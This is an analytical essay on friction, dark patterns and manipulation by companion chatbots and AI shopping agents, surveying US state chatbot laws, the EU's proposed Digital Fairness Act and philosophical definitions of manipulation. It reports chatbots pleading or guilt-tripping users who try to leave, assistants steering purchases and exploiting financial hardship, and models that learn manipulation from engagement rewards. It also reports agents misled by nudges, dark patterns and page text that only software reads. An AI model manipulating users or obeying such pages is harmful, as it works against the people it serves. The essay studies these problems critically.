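Friction protects users when it gives them a chance to avoid a serious mistake and doesn't steer them towards whatever earns the provider money. Several US states now require protective friction in companion chatbots, such as reminders to take a break. From 1 January 2027, some states will also forbid chatbots from making children feel guilty about leaving.

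### Steps worth keeping

A law that required every action to take as few steps as possible would ban some steps that protect users. A bank couldn't ask customers to confirm an irreversible payment to a stranger. A lender couldn't give borrowers a day to reconsider before a loan became binding. A health chatbot couldn't check that someone wanted it to store their diagnosis, and a companion app couldn't offer a crisis line number before logging off a user who had just mentioned suicide.

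A rule that two options must take the same number of steps would do less damage, but the bank would still break it, because confirming the payment takes two taps and abandoning it takes one. California's privacy regulations avoid this problem by letting the option that protects privacy be easier than the alternative. That works because people can usually tell which option protects privacy. It is less obvious whether letting someone leave a conversation at once protects them, because that depends on why they are leaving.

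### A test for friction

No law uses exactly this test, but four questions help to separate protective friction from the other kind:

1. Whose interest does it serve? An inspector can ask which choice the friction makes more likely and who earns money from that choice, without reading the company's emails.
2. Is it proportionate to what is at stake? A delay makes sense before someone sends their savings abroad, but not before they cancel a subscription they could restart tomorrow.
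3. Can the user skip it? One tap or one message should normally be enough.
4. Does it apply equally to choices that profit the provider? A service that asks "Are you sure?" before a cancellation should also ask before an upgrade.

A user of a companion app might type, "I can't do this any more. Goodbye," and the chatbot might reply, "Are you thinking about hurting yourself? You can call or text 988 at any time." Another user might type, "I should get some sleep," and the chatbot might reply, "Please stay. I get so lonely when you're gone." Each reply adds one message, so counting messages would not distinguish them.

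The crisis reply does well on the test. The company gains almost nothing if the user contacts 988, the US suicide and crisis line, while the user's life may be at stake. The user can also close the app without answering. The company may not treat profitable choices the same way. Its concern would look selective if its chatbot detected distress when people left but sold an upgrade to someone equally distressed.

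When a user says they are going to bed and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely, that friction doesn't protect the user, who risks nothing by leaving. It makes a longer session more likely, which may benefit the company. The user can ignore the reply, but the chatbot applies this pressure only against leaving and never pleads with users to stop chatting.

Some cases will still be disputed. When the video service warns departing customers that they'll lose their watch history, the warning helps both the customers and the service. One skippable sentence seems fair, especially if the service warns people just as clearly about automatic renewal when they join. But a fraudster on the phone can tell a victim to click past a bank's warning, so the bank may need a delay that nobody can skip. The same questions apply to the confirmation settings of agents that buy things.

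### Making people stop and think

Researchers have tested friction that makes people think before they accept an AI system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people make decisions about nutrition with an AI system's help. Some had to make their own choice first, ask for the advice or wait for it. They were less likely to rely too much on the AI than people who simply saw its advice with an explanation.

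But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, so a company that chose designs by their ratings would tend to drop the friction that worked best. The friction also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others.

More friction doesn't necessarily protect users better. In a small trial of a cartoon dog that warned people about dark patterns, warnings that required a written answer worked no better than ones people could dismiss. If people had to answer each of the dog's false alarms in writing, they might well stop reading the warnings.

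### Reminders to take a break

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not those that a business uses only for customer service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators don't have to send adults this reminder.

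The operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content for users of all ages. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that SB 243, which requires a reminder every three hours, doesn't define a "continuing" interaction or say how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count. If ten minutes is enough, a teenager who takes regular breaks could chat for most of the day without seeing a reminder. The duty also applies only when the operator actually knows the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are.

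The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) partly addresses this problem. From 1 January 2027, an operator must remind a user to take a break every three hours if it knows or "has reason to believe" that the user is a minor. An operator that sees a user discussing their eighth-grade homework would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to believe this.

New York's existing law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must tell users of all ages that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues, but the law doesn't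 mention breaks. Another section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services.

Neither California nor Oregon specifies which buttons a break reminder must have. ChatGPT's reminder, which OpenAI introduced to encourage people to take breaks, shows why this is a problem. It offers two options, "keep chatting" and "this was helpful", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*. Joshi and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology criticized these options because users can't answer that the reminder wasn't helpful, or that they are taking a break for some other reason.

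The reminder passes most of the test because it serves the user, takes only a moment to read and closes with one click. But its large "keep chatting" button makes continuing more prominent than stopping. Two equally large buttons marked "Take a break" and "Keep chatting" would be an easy improvement.

California's privacy regulations treat a bigger "yes" button as a failure of symmetry, but SB 243 requires only that its reminder be "clear and conspicuous". SB 243 could plausibly apply to ChatGPT, because the law's definition may cover general assistants. If it does, OpenAI could probably comply by adding a sentence saying that ChatGPT is not human, without changing the buttons.

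### Bans on particular techniques

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have gone further by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law left out this requirement. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor signed more bills to protect children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions.

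Other states' laws ban specific techniques. Besides Oregon's, these laws include the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026). Their chatbot provisions all take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | When the bans apply | What they forbid when a minor tries to leave | Examples of other bans |
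|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's SB 1546 | The operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | Unsolicited messages of distress, loneliness or abandonment, or other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy | Rewards meant to maximize the time users spend |
| Washington's HB 2225 | The operator knows that the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | Excessive praise, and discouraging breaks |
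| Connecticut's SB 5 | The operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18 | Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | Soliciting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship |
| New York's S. 9051-B | The operator has not established that the user is an adult | Emotional appeals, whether or not the user is leaving | Flattery, and claims to have human emotions |

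Washington and Connecticut list almost the same eight techniques but define them differently. Connecticut bans manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction", while Washington bans those that "cause" the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship, although some items on its list also refer to what a message is "designed" to do. Washington would probably have the easier case if training had produced a guilt-inducing goodbye that nobody at the company had planned.

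One guilt-inducing goodbye from a chatbot wouldn't necessarily violate these laws. Washington and Oregon require "reasonable measures" to prevent manipulative techniques, and Connecticut requires measures that meet or exceed industry standards. A regulator would therefore have to look at the company's safeguards as well as the transcript. If a chatbot used guilt in 30 percent of test conversations, that would be strong evidence that the safeguards were poor, but the laws don't set a permitted rate.

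The lists also leave out some effective tactics. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the reply that kept people longest was "I want to say one more thing", which made them curious without making them feel guilty. Oregon's ban on arousing guilt or sympathy probably wouldn't cover it. Connecticut's and Washington's laws might, because they also ban statements designed to discourage breaks, but a company could argue that it was just offering more conversation.

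Oregon's law distinguishes the two goodbyes quite well. It forbids a reply that expresses loneliness to a minor but requires the crisis referral for users of any age. If someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral, the chatbot must intervene further, drawing on clinical best practice. A limit of one message after a goodbye could have blocked that help.

These laws would do little for customers of the video service, because they generally exempt chatbots that handle only customer service, though New York exempts them only if they can't respond on other topics. Oregon, Washington and Connecticut also don't extend their protection against guilt to adults using companion apps.

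### When a ban also catches protection

The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to vague terms in Washington's bill and called for objective requirements based on concrete product features. Vagueness can also lead companies to withdraw a service. According to DLA Piper (2026), Connecticut's definition appears to cover every general-purpose consumer chatbot, so the law may function as a ban on providing chatbots to under-18s. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a narrower definition over a similar concern.

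The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes Connecticut's definition as more targeted, because it covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship and excludes task-specific tools. DLA Piper's reading seems more accurate for a general assistant that remembers its users, because the definition doesn't require companionship to be a chatbot's main purpose.

New York's ban is broader still, covering generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, with exceptions for some business and research tools. It prohibits twelve kinds of feature, and the state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Gluck told the Associated Press the wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

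One provision bans unprompted questions or content about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. This would stop a chatbot from probing a lonely teenager's feelings to keep them talking. But suppose the teenager asks for help with algebra and adds, "Not that it matters, I won't be around for the exam." The chatbot could reasonably ask whether they are safe. That should count as a direct response to the remark, and New York's other law requires crisis referrals. But a cautious company might train the chatbot to ignore less obvious hints and stick to the algebra.

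Another provision prevents a chatbot from using health or personal information that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This makes it harder for the chatbot to base emotional appeals on what the minor confided earlier. But it also seems to mean that a teenager who mentioned a peanut allergy yesterday would have to mention it again before asking for a recipe today. A narrower rule could ban using such information to prolong a conversation or sell something, while allowing its use for safety.

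New York's law also adds friction through age checks. A user can establish that they are a minor just by saying so, but in the absence of more detailed state rules, a user's word isn't enough to establish that they are an adult. The operator must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or lets the user remain anonymous to the operator. It must generally delete the information immediately after the check.

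Of these two paths, the one to the more restricted chatbot is easier, which protects children. Adults who take the other path must give up time and some privacy, even if they only want a chatbot that remembers their allergies. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law, and could use them to simplify the checks and explain when a chatbot may ask a child whether they are all right.

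## What rules could apply when an agent chooses or buys for the user?

Rules for agents could require users to choose in advance which purchases need their approval, and require agents to disclose when someone is paying them to suggest a product. The European Commission proposed both in November 2026. Counting clicks would help people less when they use agents, because an agent can complete a long cancellation process in seconds.

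### Influence without clicks

Suppose a customer tells an agent, "Cancel my video subscription and find me something cheaper." The customer doesn't have to go through the six screens, but also doesn't see most of the agent's search for a new service.

The agent may compare only five of thirty services because those five publish their prices in a form it can read. It may put one of them first because that service pays the agent's provider. If the default settings let it spend €15 a month without asking, it may sign the customer up immediately. Even if it does ask, a message like "I've found the best deal. Shall I go ahead?" gives the customer nothing to compare the deal with.

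In these examples, the agent steers its user, but a website can also steer the agent. A video service might label its most expensive plan "recommended for most households", and the agent might choose the plan because of the label. The customer overpays in both cases, but a different company is at fault. A regulator would want the provider's instructions and payment records if it were investigating the agent's provider. If it were investigating the website, it would need the page as the agent received it, which may differ from the page a person sees.

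Experiments such as those by Wu and colleagues have shown that assistants can steer users. An agent could also use the same tricks as websites. *AI shopping agents*, an analysis of UK consumer law by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a false countdown timer next to a request to authorize a purchase. The agent's provider would have a motive to add such a timer if it received a percentage of the sale.

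### Can websites manipulate agents?

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents shop in a realistic online store. They used their framework, ABxLab, to vary the prices, ratings and psychological nudges on the pages. All three shifted the agents' choices substantially and in predictable directions.

A user who wants good value would want an agent to respond to prices and ratings. It's harder to defend an agent being swayed by a nudge, which can make a product more appealing without making it better. Agents can be swayed this way even though they don't get tired or bored. If millions of people use the same agent, a shop that finds a phrase that works on it can influence what it buys for all of them.

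*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested outright dark patterns. The researchers altered the page code of 55 real consumer websites to add nine types of dark pattern, and wrote 313 tasks for the sites. They tested five agents and 29 people on the altered sites. Most of the people didn't notice the additions.

The agents and the people were both particularly susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted more obvious dark patterns. Trick questions and hidden information were also among the most effective patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment with American adults.

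None of these three patterns needs an extra click. A pre-ticked insurance box works because leaving it ticked takes no steps. A symmetry rule might apply if refusing the insurance took a click and accepting it took none, but it wouldn't help with a confusing question whose two answers are equally easy to select. Rules against deceptive wording and hidden charges therefore matter more to an agent's user than a limit on the length of a cancellation process.

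The agents in both studies ran on models from 2025, and tricks that worked on them may not work on newer models. Websites could also develop tricks that people would never see, because a page can contain text that only software reads. WhatsApp's help pages apparently included such text by mistake.

An agent could avoid some of these problems if it did not have to interpret a page. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück University, has proposed standard software connections for buying, cancelling and withdrawing from contracts, with confirmation built in. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes the idea as making the law "agent-ready". An agent could then send a cancellation in a fixed format, much as a person in Germany can press a button with a fixed label. The agent would still need a trustworthy source of information to decide what to buy.

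### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026, and companies don't have to comply with any of it yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, first have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. According to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, all of them would be binding by 2030 at the latest under the timetable.

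The proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also add a chapter on digital fairness, and any breach of that chapter would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

Article 10 contains a general ban on online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would cover any trader with an online interface, including the video service even if it shows only its own catalogue. Because the test is what an interface is likely to do, a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the designer intended or find customers who had been fooled.

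It's less clear how the ban would apply to conversation. A regulator would have to treat a chatbot's replies as part of how the company designs or operates its interface. That seems reasonable, since the replies are most of what the customer sees, but a company could argue that Article 10 is about layouts and buttons.

The proposal also has a blacklist of 62 practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, and Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the ten include:

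- fake notifications
- false claims that a product is almost sold out
- repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision
- needlessly complicated ways to refuse
- presenting refusal as the wrong choice
- making it look as if the highlighted option is the only one

Some of these rules suit chatbots well. If the video service's chatbot kept making offers after a customer had decided to cancel, a regulator could act without showing that the offers had changed anyone's mind. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as a repeated attempt. The ban on presenting refusal as the wrong choice would cover at least some confirmshaming.

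Xinhua reports that the proposal would make digital subscriptions easier to cancel and ensure access to human customer service. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly confirmed it. Busch welcomes this rule but points out that it doesn't cover trials that cost a symbolic amount, such as one euro. A publisher could therefore avoid the rule by charging 99 cents, which was the price of some trials at the newspaper Miller and colleagues studied.

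### Off switches for addictive features

Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let people turn these features off. In a companion app, users might be able to turn off unprompted messages or teasers at the end of a reply, depending on which interactions the final text covers.

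The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision, which could matter a great deal for companion apps. When a chatbot answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", the user may stay for another hour without buying anything. A regulator could argue that the reply distorted a commercial decision and use the general rules on unfair practices to protect adults too, whereas most American bans on guilt-inducing goodbyes protect only minors.

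### Choosing when the agent must ask

Articles 26 and 27 of the proposal cover automated systems. Article 3 defines these as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without needing a human to intervene. The software doesn't have to meet the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act. Dolejš reports that the law firm Bristows therefore thinks simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules may be covered too. That could include a printer that reorders its own ink, an example of automated contracting from another law firm, Freshfields.

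Article 26 would still cover an agent whose user approved every purchase, because the definition depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that can only recommend products would probably fall outside Article 26, but the general ban in Article 10 could still apply to it.

Article 26 applies both to a retailer's own shopping assistant and to an independent agent that buys from many shops. The first time someone uses the agent, they must choose one of three levels of autonomy: confirming every contract, confirming only those that meet certain criteria, or confirming none. The criteria could include a maximum price. The provider must record the choice in a form the user can keep and let the user change it at any time.

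Suppose a user is looking for a coffee machine and, at the middle level, has asked to confirm anything that costs more than €100.

| User's choice | €90 machine, no conflict of interest | €130 machine, no conflict of interest | €90 machine, provider earns a commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | Agent asks | Agent asks | Agent discloses the commission and asks |
| Confirm above €100 | Agent buys | Agent asks | Agent discloses the commission and asks |
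| Confirm nothing | Agent buys | Agent buys | Agent discloses the commission and asks |

When the agent asks the user to confirm a purchase, it must first give them key information, including the price and the seller's identity. Users keep all their consumer rights when they use an agent, even if they chose not to confirm any purchases. Someone whose agent bought the wrong coffee machine online could generally still withdraw from the contract within 14 days.

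Article 26 doesn't cover financial services. It would require the user to choose a level before an agent could reorder washing powder, but not before it bought insurance or an investment, where a mistake could cost far more. Separate financial rules may apply.

Article 27 eases the duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. That makes some sense, because two programs can arrange a delivery of printer ink without a page designed for a person to read. But the buyer may want to check later what the agent agreed to, and should be able to.

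The proposal treats an agent as acting for the person who uses it. A US federal appeals court took a similar view in August 2026, when it vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that under a federal computer-crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, according to the law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026). The ruling doesn't establish that a shop must give every agent access, or that an agent must put its user's interests first.

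### When someone pays the agent

The last column of the table shows the strictest rule. Under Article 26(4)(b), if an agent's provider earns anything from suggesting a contract or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must tell the user and wait for confirmation, whatever level the user has chosen. The recitals give sponsored suggestions as an example.

William Fry compares this to the duty of loyalty that human agents owe the people they represent. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own within the user's limits, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask the user each time it had a conflict of interest. This gives providers that want to offer full autonomy a good reason not to take commissions.

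The rule slows down purchases that profit the provider, which is almost the opposite of what a dark pattern does. But it applies whatever the stakes, and the user can't turn it off. Someone who lets an agent reorder €4 dishwasher tablets would have to approve every order if the provider earned a few cents from it. After twenty such requests, they might well approve the twenty-first without reading it, even if it was for a €400 dishwasher. Lawmakers could let a user approve small repeat orders in advance, as long as the user had seen the commission once and the price hadn't changed.

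A confirmation also protects people only if they respond to the information in it. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. Article 26 requires more than a label, because nothing happens until the user agrees. But the user would still rely on the agent's description of the product, and may not know what else was available.

### Circumvention and fines

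Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. For example, a provider couldn't show a huge button for "confirm nothing" and put the other two levels of autonomy behind a link. An off switch that reset itself after every update would probably break the rule too. An inspector could check for both by using the product, but less obvious cases would require an argument about whether the design undermined the user's choice.

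For widespread infringements that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if that turnover is unknown. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €500 million in the countries concerned, the Commission's maximum would be €600 million and the national maximum would be at least €20 million.

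### Would the controls leave the work to users?

Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer protection commissioner, promised "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, sees that as part of the problem. She welcomes the blacklist but objects that Article 17 makes people turn off addictive features that companies have deliberately designed and tested. She fears that, as with cookie banners, confusing settings will annoy everyone and companies will then use that annoyance to argue for weakening the law.

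The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. It rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and make services less pleasant to use. Some people like autoplay and would have to turn it back on. But in the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. People who answer consultations aren't typical consumers, so this doesn't show what most users would want.

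Earlier evidence gives some support to Domínguez de Olazábal. In the pop-up experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, people rarely went beyond the first page, and an off switch in a settings menu could be even easier to miss. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether some features covered by Article 17 might already be unlawful as manipulation, and worries that companies could use the off switch as a defence. The final text could rule out that defence by stating that offering the switch doesn't make a manipulative feature lawful.

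Article 26 is less open to this criticism because the user has to choose a level, so the provider can't rely on a default. But people make the choice the first time they use the agent, when they know least about how well it shops. Someone might choose full autonomy to get started and never think about it again. An annual reminder listing the agent's purchases would give them a better basis for deciding.

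### Overlapping laws and a list that may lag

Domínguez de Olazábal also wants lawmakers to clarify how Article 10 relates to existing consumer law and the Digital Services Act. Busch's first impression is that the new rules fit in well because they cover subjects that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave out, such as influencer marketing, virtual currencies in games and shopping agents. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work on agents, so he isn't entirely independent of that part of the proposal.

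His reply is convincing for shopping agents but less so for dark patterns, which the Digital Services Act already covers on platforms. Where the proposal overlaps with another law, the other law is meant to prevail. But Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the proposal would treat references to that directive as references to the new regulation. A platform could try to argue that each law leaves the matter to the other. A court would probably reject that, because the two laws don't overlap on practices that the Digital Services Act excludes, but a sentence in the final text could prevent the argument.

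Companies may also invent new dark patterns faster than lawmakers can ban them. The Commission could itself add new dark patterns to the blacklist, through what EU law calls a delegated act. Under the current directive, only the legislature can change the list. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops.

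The EU's treaties limit how far this can go, because they reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Companies might challenge a new entry that banned a whole way of doing business. In the meantime, the general ban in Article 10 could cover a new tactic, but a regulator would have to show that the tactic was likely to deceive or manipulate users or materially distort their decisions. For a conversational tactic, that could require an experiment like the one De Freitas and colleagues ran on how chatbots respond to goodbyes.

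The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The current directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair judgment. Sibony and colleagues approve of recognizing personal circumstances, whereas Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. Courts might have to decide whether being short of money is grave enough. Many assistants exploited that circumstance in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

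### Buying a vacuum cleaner

Suppose the proposal became law as it stands. A user in Belgium has chosen to confirm only purchases above €200, and tells the agent, "Buy me a quiet vacuum cleaner for under €200." The agent checks six shops and finds two suitable models. One costs €149 and earns the provider nothing. The other costs €189, is about as quiet, and comes from a shop that pays the provider an 8 percent commission, about €15.

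If the agent chooses the €149 model, it can buy it immediately. The shop's order page has a pre-ticked box for a €29 extended guarantee. If the agent overlooks the box, the total is €178, which is below the limit, so the agent doesn't ask the user for approval. EU law already entitles consumers to a refund for extras added through a pre-ticked box, but the user would first have to notice the charge.

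Trick wording would be harder to deal with. If the shop asked a confusing question and the agent answered it wrongly, the user could complain under Article 10. The shop might reply that Article 10 protects consumers and that it had misled software. That defence would be weak if the law treats the agent as acting for the consumer, but the final text would be safer if it mentioned pages that mislead a consumer's agent. The agent's provider might share the blame if the trick was well known and the agent kept falling for it.

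If the agent selects the €189 model, it has to stop, disclose the commission and ask for confirmation, even though the price is under €200. It must also give the price and the name of the shop. It can't claim that only one is left if there are fifty in stock, or label the refusal button "No, I'll settle for a worse one". If the user said no and the agent kept suggesting the same machine, the ban on repeated attempts could apply.

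If the user approved and then found the €149 model the next day, they could generally still withdraw from the contract. The agent could use the shop's withdrawal function for them, assuming the provider hadn't made returns slower than purchases.

### What steering would remain lawful?

The agent could still recommend the €189 vacuum cleaner because of the commission, as long as it disclosed the commission and the user agreed. It could describe the machine warmly and accurately. Article 26, as William Fry and Dolejš describe it, does not require the agent to mention the cheaper model when it asks for the user's agreement. The rules on misleading omissions, which the proposal carries over from the current directive, might require it if the user needed that information to make an informed decision, but the regulator would have to argue this case by case.

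The agent could also favour a famous brand because of a bias its model learned in training. Without a payment or a conflict of interest, the agent wouldn't have to disclose anything or ask for extra confirmation. The user might still pay €40 too much, and a mirror test wouldn't detect the bias.

An agent can also influence the user's purchase by choosing which shops to search. EU law already requires services that let people search across different sellers to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. It is less clear how that would work for an agent that shows its user no ranking and buys the first result. British guidance is more specific about the search itself. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) summarizes advice from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that AI agents used for comparison services should clearly disclose how much of the market they cover,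 what data they searched, how they rank the results and any links with suppliers.

The authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* also warns businesses that they are responsible if their agent breaks the law. A retailer couldn't blame the AI model behind its shopping assistant for a false claim about a vacuum cleaner. But an agent could still steer the user to an expensive vacuum cleaner by accurately summarizing a selective set of six shops. With a record of the search, the user or a regulator could at least check which cheaper vacuum cleaners the agent had found and which shops it had never looked at.

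## Would a definition based on intent work better?

A definition based on intent would help regulators decide how much to blame a company, but it would be less useful for finding manipulation. It would cover tactics that no regulator has listed and spare companies that have merely built something badly. But a model can learn in training to manipulate people without anyone intending it, and a regulator who looked only for intent might miss this.

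### The case for intent

Most people would blame the video service less if its six cancellation screens were left over from an old billing system than if it had built them to trap customers. A definition based on intent reflects that difference.

Intent also helps to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Suppose a chatbot accurately tells a departing customer that a rival service doesn't have the dinosaur series, and the customer decides to stay. Another company's chatbot gets the same result with flattery. A study that recorded only who stayed would not show that the first company wanted its customers to know what they would lose, while the second only wanted them to keep paying.

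The best argument for a definition based on intent may be that nobody can list every tactic in advance. For example, the new state bans on chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving may not all cover the reply "I want to say one more thing". If a company had told its chatbot to use any means to keep people from leaving, an intent-based rule would cover that reply and any tactic that replaced it.

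A company might answer that its chatbot has to word things somehow, so some influence is unavoidable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle responds to a similar defence of nudges. A passenger in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, he says, but if he deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door so that the rival is late for the interview, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

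### What does a manipulator aim at?

Philosophers disagree about which intention makes influence manipulative. Noggle proposed one of the best-known answers in 1996. As Michael Klenk summarizes it in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. For example, the manipulator might want the other person to believe something the evidence doesn't support or feel something the situation doesn't call for.

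On this account, a company manipulates people if it has its companion app say "Please don't leave, I need you!" while thinking that guilt towards software is out of place. A company that believed its chatbot would suffer might be badly mistaken, but it wouldn't be manipulating anyone. The account is harder to apply when a language model generates the message without anyone having written it, because the model may have no view about how guilty a person ought to feel, and the company may never have thought about it.

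Noggle's account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, while others treat it as a kind of pressure. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), also by Noggle, argues that each view covers only some of the clear cases and tries to unite the two views. A chatbot could use both trickery and pressure in one cancellation, by exaggerating what the customer will lose and then asking again and again.

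*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, and that person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it.

Software is well suited to hidden influence. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, compares software to a cafeteria that rearranges its food for each person who walks in. People also stop noticing an app once they are used to it, and concentrate on what they are doing with it. In one of Susser's examples, a fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual and, without adding any extra screens to get through, suggested "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep program.

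But some manipulation is visible. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a father who doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She knows what he is doing, and most people would still call it manipulation. A companion app's plea is similar. A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that the user sees the plea but not the motive behind it, such as a target for time spent in the app. That reply would fail if the company published the target.

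Klenk's own view is that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this carelessness but, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, gave up the word because it made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators are clever schemers. A manipulator may say something true or false, openly or secretly, as long as it works.

Suppose the video service tries ten farewell messages on its customers and keeps the one that produces the fewest cancellations. If it never checks whether that message helped anyone decide, it is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if every word is true. A regulator could look for evidence of this indifference in the company's test records, which would be easier than proving that a manager wanted to deceive people.

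Klenk also allows for manipulation that nobody intended. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* draws the important boundary between accidental and non-accidental influence, so recommender systems and generative AI could count as manipulative. The main drawback for lawmakers is that this definition is so broad. A catchy jingle doesn't reveal any reason to buy toothpaste, and the advertiser doesn't care whether it does, but few people want to ban jingles. A law based on indifference would need a further condition, such as serious harm.

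### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

AI researchers have the same disagreements, and it is also unclear what it means for software to intend something. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed existing definitions and found that they draw on four elements.

| Element | What it means for an AI system | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
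| Incentive | Changing people's behaviour or beliefs would earn the system more reward in training | A system may have an incentive and never act on it |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how its actions serve an objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | People may be wrong about this, and asking them can prompt a "yes" |
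| Harm | The influence leaves people worse off | Someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and what counts as worse |

Incentives are the easiest of these to connect to a company's decisions. If a company rewards a model for every minute that a user stays, pleading with a user who is about to leave may earn more reward than saying "Goodnight". The model may still never plead, perhaps because it never tried pleading in training.

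Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including and excluding intent. Nobody can apply a definition that includes intent without a way to measure it, but a definition that leaves it out may cover accidents. For example, a system often acts at random during training, and it might once produce a message that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. Calling that manipulation seems too strict if the system doesn't keep producing such messages.

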